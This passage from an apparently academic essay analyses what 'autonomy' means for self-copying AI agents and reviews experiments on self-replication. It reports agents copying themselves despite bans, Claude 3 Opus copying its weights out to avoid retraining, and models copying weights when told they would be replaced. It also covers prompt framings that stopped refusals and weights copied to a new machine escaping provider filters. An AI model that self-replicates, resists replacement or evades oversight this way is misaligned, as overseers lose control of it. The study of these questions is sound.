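Rana and Singh's five properties describe what a self-copying system can do, but not what leads it to copy itself. A Tierra program copies itself because that is what its code does, while the Palisade agents did so because they were prompted to. Both can reasonably be called autonomous, but in different senses.

### Four meanings of "autonomous"

The word has at least four meanings in writing about self-copying:

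1. No human acts during the copying. Pan and colleagues and Air and colleagues mean this when they report that their agents replicated autonomously.
2. The program needs no host program. Spafford used this to distinguish worms from viruses.
3. The system produces and maintains its own parts. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis. On their definition, as Hintze summarises it, life is a network that produces its own components and its own boundary.
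4. The system acts on goals of its own. Nisioti and colleagues call a system autotelic if it can learn to represent, generate, select and pursue its own goals.

| | No human acts during the copying | Runs without a host program | Produces and maintains its own parts | Acts on its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Yes, once someone runs the host | No | No | No |
| Conventional worm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
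| Tierra's ancestor program | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent that copies its weights | Yes, after the first prompt | Yes | No | Disputed |

The third column's strictness seems justified for Tierra. Programs there build their offspring, but the ancestor cannot repair its own code after a mutation. It also doesn't make its own boundary, since the simulated computer stops other programs from writing in its memory.

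Autopoiesis, in which a system maintains itself, is separate from self-replication. A mule maintains its body but is normally sterile, while von Neumann's automaton can reproduce but can't repair itself. Hintze thinks language models come close to autopoiesis because they already write code and training data used to build language models. Hintze seems to be confusing the two properties, since a model that helps make another model isn't maintaining itself.

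### Copying as a means to a goal

In the older theories, copying follows from running the program. A virus may wait for a certain date to copy itself, but its author wrote that condition into the code, where a reader can look for it.

Copying itself is only one of the things an agent might do when given a goal. For example, an agent that has to keep a website responsive during a busy hour could start a second copy of itself to share the work, move to a faster machine, turn away some requests, or report that it cannot handle the load. The model's output, not the harness, determines the choice, and that output depends on the wording of the goal, the available tools and what has happened so far. Nisioti and colleagues mention existing agents that copy themselves for this kind of practical reason, starting "siblings" to divide up a task.

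Air and colleagues repeat an argument, which they trace to Stephen Omohundro, that an agent with a long task does better the longer it survives, the more resources it controls and the less likely anyone is to shut it down. Copies could help with all three. This is a reason to expect copying from agents with very different tasks, but it doesn't establish that any particular agent will copy itself, because copying may take more resources than the task justifies or the agent's instructions may forbid it.

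Fred Cohen's definition of a virus is hard to apply to language-model agents because it requires a copy in every history of the machine. If the candidate virus is an agent's weights and harness, those histories include every prompt the agent might receive. An agent asked to translate a letter will normally translate it without copying itself, so the weights and harness fail the definition. A compiler without its own source code fails for the same reason. If the candidate also includes a prompt telling the agent to copy itself, the goal is set, but the candidate still fails if the agent refuses even once.

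The probabilistic version of the definition proposed earlier allows for refusals, but a single probability doesn't show when an agent copies itself. Two agents could each copy themselves in half of all trials, one at random, whatever the task, and the other whenever its server is overloaded and never otherwise. If half the trials involve an overload, the two agents have the same probability, yet tests on a quiet server would detect copying only by the first. A better definition makes the probability a function, p(g, c), of the goal g and the circumstances c. Cohen's definition requires p(g, c) = 1 for every g and c. For an agent, researchers should measure how p(g, c) varies, which they can only estimate by running the agent many times under different conditions.

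### What the Palisade refusals measure

When Air and colleagues told agents to break into a machine and install a copy there, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 122B refused more than half the time. Claude Opus 4 never refused, while Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused 14% and 10% of the time.

The refusal rate also varied greatly between targets. Qwen3.5 122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second, and 78% of 421 against the third. Every copy had the same weights, so the difference must come from the prompts and the surroundings. Air and colleagues suspected that the third target's name, which appeared in the prompt, was causing refusals, and they introduced an alternative target with another name. They also varied the opening of the prompt and found that describing the task as a security contest, a safety evaluation or an authorised test could prevent refusals.

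These figures are weak evidence of whether a model is inclined to copy itself. The Qwen models often refused because the task involved "unauthorized access", but a model that objects to breaking in may have no objection to copying itself onto a machine it is allowed to use. The runs that went ahead are also weak evidence, because the neutral version of the prompt told the agent that it had full permissions and no restrictions, and that it must not stop until the second agent was running.

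### Copying without an instruction to copy

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves when the task did not mention copying. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who wrote about introspection.) They ran 21 models on Kubernetes, a system that companies use to run services on groups of computers. Each agent was one of the services. In the first scenario, which each model attempted ten times, the agent's load rose too high, and the prompt told it to take "appropriate measures" to bring the load back to a healthy level.

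Every model in the main results copied itself in at least seven of its ten trials. This is less alarming than it sounds, because starting more instances is the usual way to handle an overloaded service. The agent needed only one command to raise the number of instances, and Kubernetes then started them. The commercial models also ran on their companies' servers, so copying one of those agents did not copy the model's weights.

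Zhang and colleagues therefore measured excess copying with an overuse rate, the share of trials in which the agent made more copies than the task required. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5 72B both solved the problem in every trial. Claude made an average of two copies per trial and never too many, whereas Qwen averaged 6.6 and made too many every time. The paper's main finding, that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, refers to this excess. Air and colleagues instead cite it as showing that over half of the models attempted to replicate.

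For four models, the researchers then added a ban on using any of the cluster's resources. In a further version they kept the ban and added a threat that an agent that failed its task would be shut down and replaced. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent copied itself:

| Model | No ban | Ban | Ban and threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
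| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The same ban on replication in the prompt stopped one model completely and had no effect on another. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models ceased all replication under the ban, but their figures show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also interpret o4-mini's change from 20% to 30% as a tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake. That change is one trial out of ten, although excess copying also rose, from no trials to two. The threat gave the agent an extra reason to finish its task, so the test cannot distinguish concern for survival from greater effort.

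In the second scenario, an automated process kept shutting down instances of the agent's service, and the agent was prompted to keep the service continuously available. An agent could avoid the shutdowns by setting up a new, separate group of instances. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven of ten trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 in nine of ten, although Claude Sonnet 4 had never made too many copies in the first scenario. Llama 3.1 70B copied itself in seven trials of the first scenario but in none of the second.

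An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), attributes such copying to "autonomous intent", an internal decision based on the state of the system rather than on an outside command. The agents did choose on their own to copy themselves, but the prompt supplied the goal that copying served. Setting up a new group of instances is a fairly direct way to obey an instruction to keep a service running, so it isn't good evidence that the agents had a goal of surviving.

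Zhang and colleagues also conclude that models copy themselves less recklessly when they reason step by step before acting. In the first scenario, Qwen3 32B made too many copies in 80% of trials with reasoning and in 100% without it. In the second, the published figures go the other way, with 70% and 40%. The paper relies there on a combined risk score:

> score = R × (O / 2 + N / 2)

R is the share of trials with any copying, O is the overuse rate, and N is the total number of copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper reports scores of 0.70 with reasoning and 0.85 without. But if O is 0.4, the score cannot exceed 0.70 even when R and N are both 1, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. The evidence that reasoning helps therefore comes mostly from the first scenario.

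Air and colleagues summarise other tests that gave the model more specific reasons to act. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Alexander Meinke and colleagues found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning they would be replaced. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported in 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

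Together, these experiments suggest that models copy themselves in response to particular situations, and may do so without being told to. None of the experiments shows a model with a standing goal of making copies.

### Do language-model agents have goals of their own?

Philosophers disagree about whether such behaviour counts as acting on a goal at all. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models are not autonomous agents because they do not adequately meet three conditions:

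- Individuality: an agent produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: what is good or bad for the agent follows from what it needs in order to continue.
- Interactional asymmetry: the agent is the source of its dealings with the environment and adjusts them according to its own norms.

Barandiaran and Almendros's example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism produces its membrane and the network of chemical reactions inside it. Because it has to keep these going, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it changes its movement accordingly. A language model, by contrast, depends on people to build and maintain it. Its training objective comes from outside, and it doesn't fall apart if it fails at a task. It does nothing until it receives a prompt. They concede that a harness partly changes this last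 point, since the model's earlier output can shape its later input.

They add that a model can often find the mistakes in its output when someone asks, but never notices them otherwise. This seems out of date for agents, because the Toronto worm read the error after a failed attempt and tried something else. They could reply that the harness had put the error into the prompt. But a bacterium also needs an outside signal to detect sugar, so their case depends mainly on the first two conditions.

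In their terms, a system that works without human intervention is only automatic unless it also defines its own identity and norms. The first of the four meanings in the table therefore does not count as autonomy, and copying itself across a thousand machines would not be enough to make an agent autonomous.

The opposing view, which Barandiaran and Almendros set out before rejecting it, defines the mind by its capacity to draw inferences from representations of the world. If you read that it will rain and take an umbrella, what matters is the inference that you will need one, and a language model can make that inference too. The philosopher Luciano Floridi requires only that an agent can act without outside direction. He describes systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence".

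The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learns. In supervised learning, training pushes each output towards a given correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things out and training favours whatever leads to reward. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) argues that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents. Systems of both kinds learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but Butlin argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning also learns to do well over a whole episode by using the effects of its outputs on what happens next. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023) goes further, claiming that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase.

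Under this criterion, whether a language model is an agent would depend on how it was trained. Training by reward on tasks that take many steps gives a model experience of consequences, which learning to predict the next token in existing text does not. Air and colleagues report that the leading companies are training models to pursue goals over longer periods, so later agents could have a better claim to agency than earlier ones by Butlin's standard. This training would change very little by Barandiaran and Almendros's standard, because people would still choose the rewards and the model would still not sustain itself.

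The disagreement is mainly about where a goal has to come from. The agent in the second Shanghai scenario resembled the bacterium in that its service would have ended unless it acted, but continuing mattered only because the prompt made it the task. The dispute matters little for predicting whether an agent will copy itself, since p(g, c) has the same values on either view. But Butlin's criterion is more helpful for prediction, because it identifies the training that would make a model's outputs depend on what copying achieves.

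### How a goal passes to a copy

A copy can inherit a goal through its prompt. In the Palisade chain across four machines, the original prompt required the agent to start a second agent once it had broken in. The prompt contained the second agent's instructions in quotation marks, with blanks for the user name, password and address. The second agent was to install the model on the new machine, copy across the file that held the original prompt, and start the harness with that prompt.

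The text was the same on every machine, although each agent had to attack a different target. Air and colleagues supplied the one part of the goal that had to change by setting up each machine so that the name `target-1` led to the next machine in the chain.

The agent copied the file exactly, so the goal could not vary, and anything else in the prompt would have been copied too, like the excess baggage in Thompson's quine. If each agent instead wrote its successor's instructions in its own words, the goal could change a little each time, and versions that led to more copying would become more common whether or not they preserved the original task. Hintze makes a similar point in a note at the end of the manuscript, asking any AI model that reads it not to make itself evolve. Hintze warns that traits not under selection drift away, so after enough generations a model's descendants would no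 longer be the same as the model.

An agent that copies its weights also passes on tendencies that its prompt does not mention, such as refusing certain requests. Air and colleagues note that further training can remove a public model's safety training, and copies of the altered weights would lack it too. When a Claude agent installs Qwen and gives it the same prompt, the new agent inherits the stated goal but not Claude's tendencies. The difference can be large. In these experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 10% of the time and Qwen3.5 122B refused 62% of the time at its first target, though their prompts were not identical.

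Some restraints, such as content filters, run on the provider's servers and are not part of the model's weights or prompt. When Hintze asked Claude Opus 5.5 directly for a self-replicating genome, the provider's content filter blocked the request, although the same model had written all the study's ancestral genomes while working as a coding agent. An agent that copied only its weights, harness and prompt to another machine would run there without this kind of filter.
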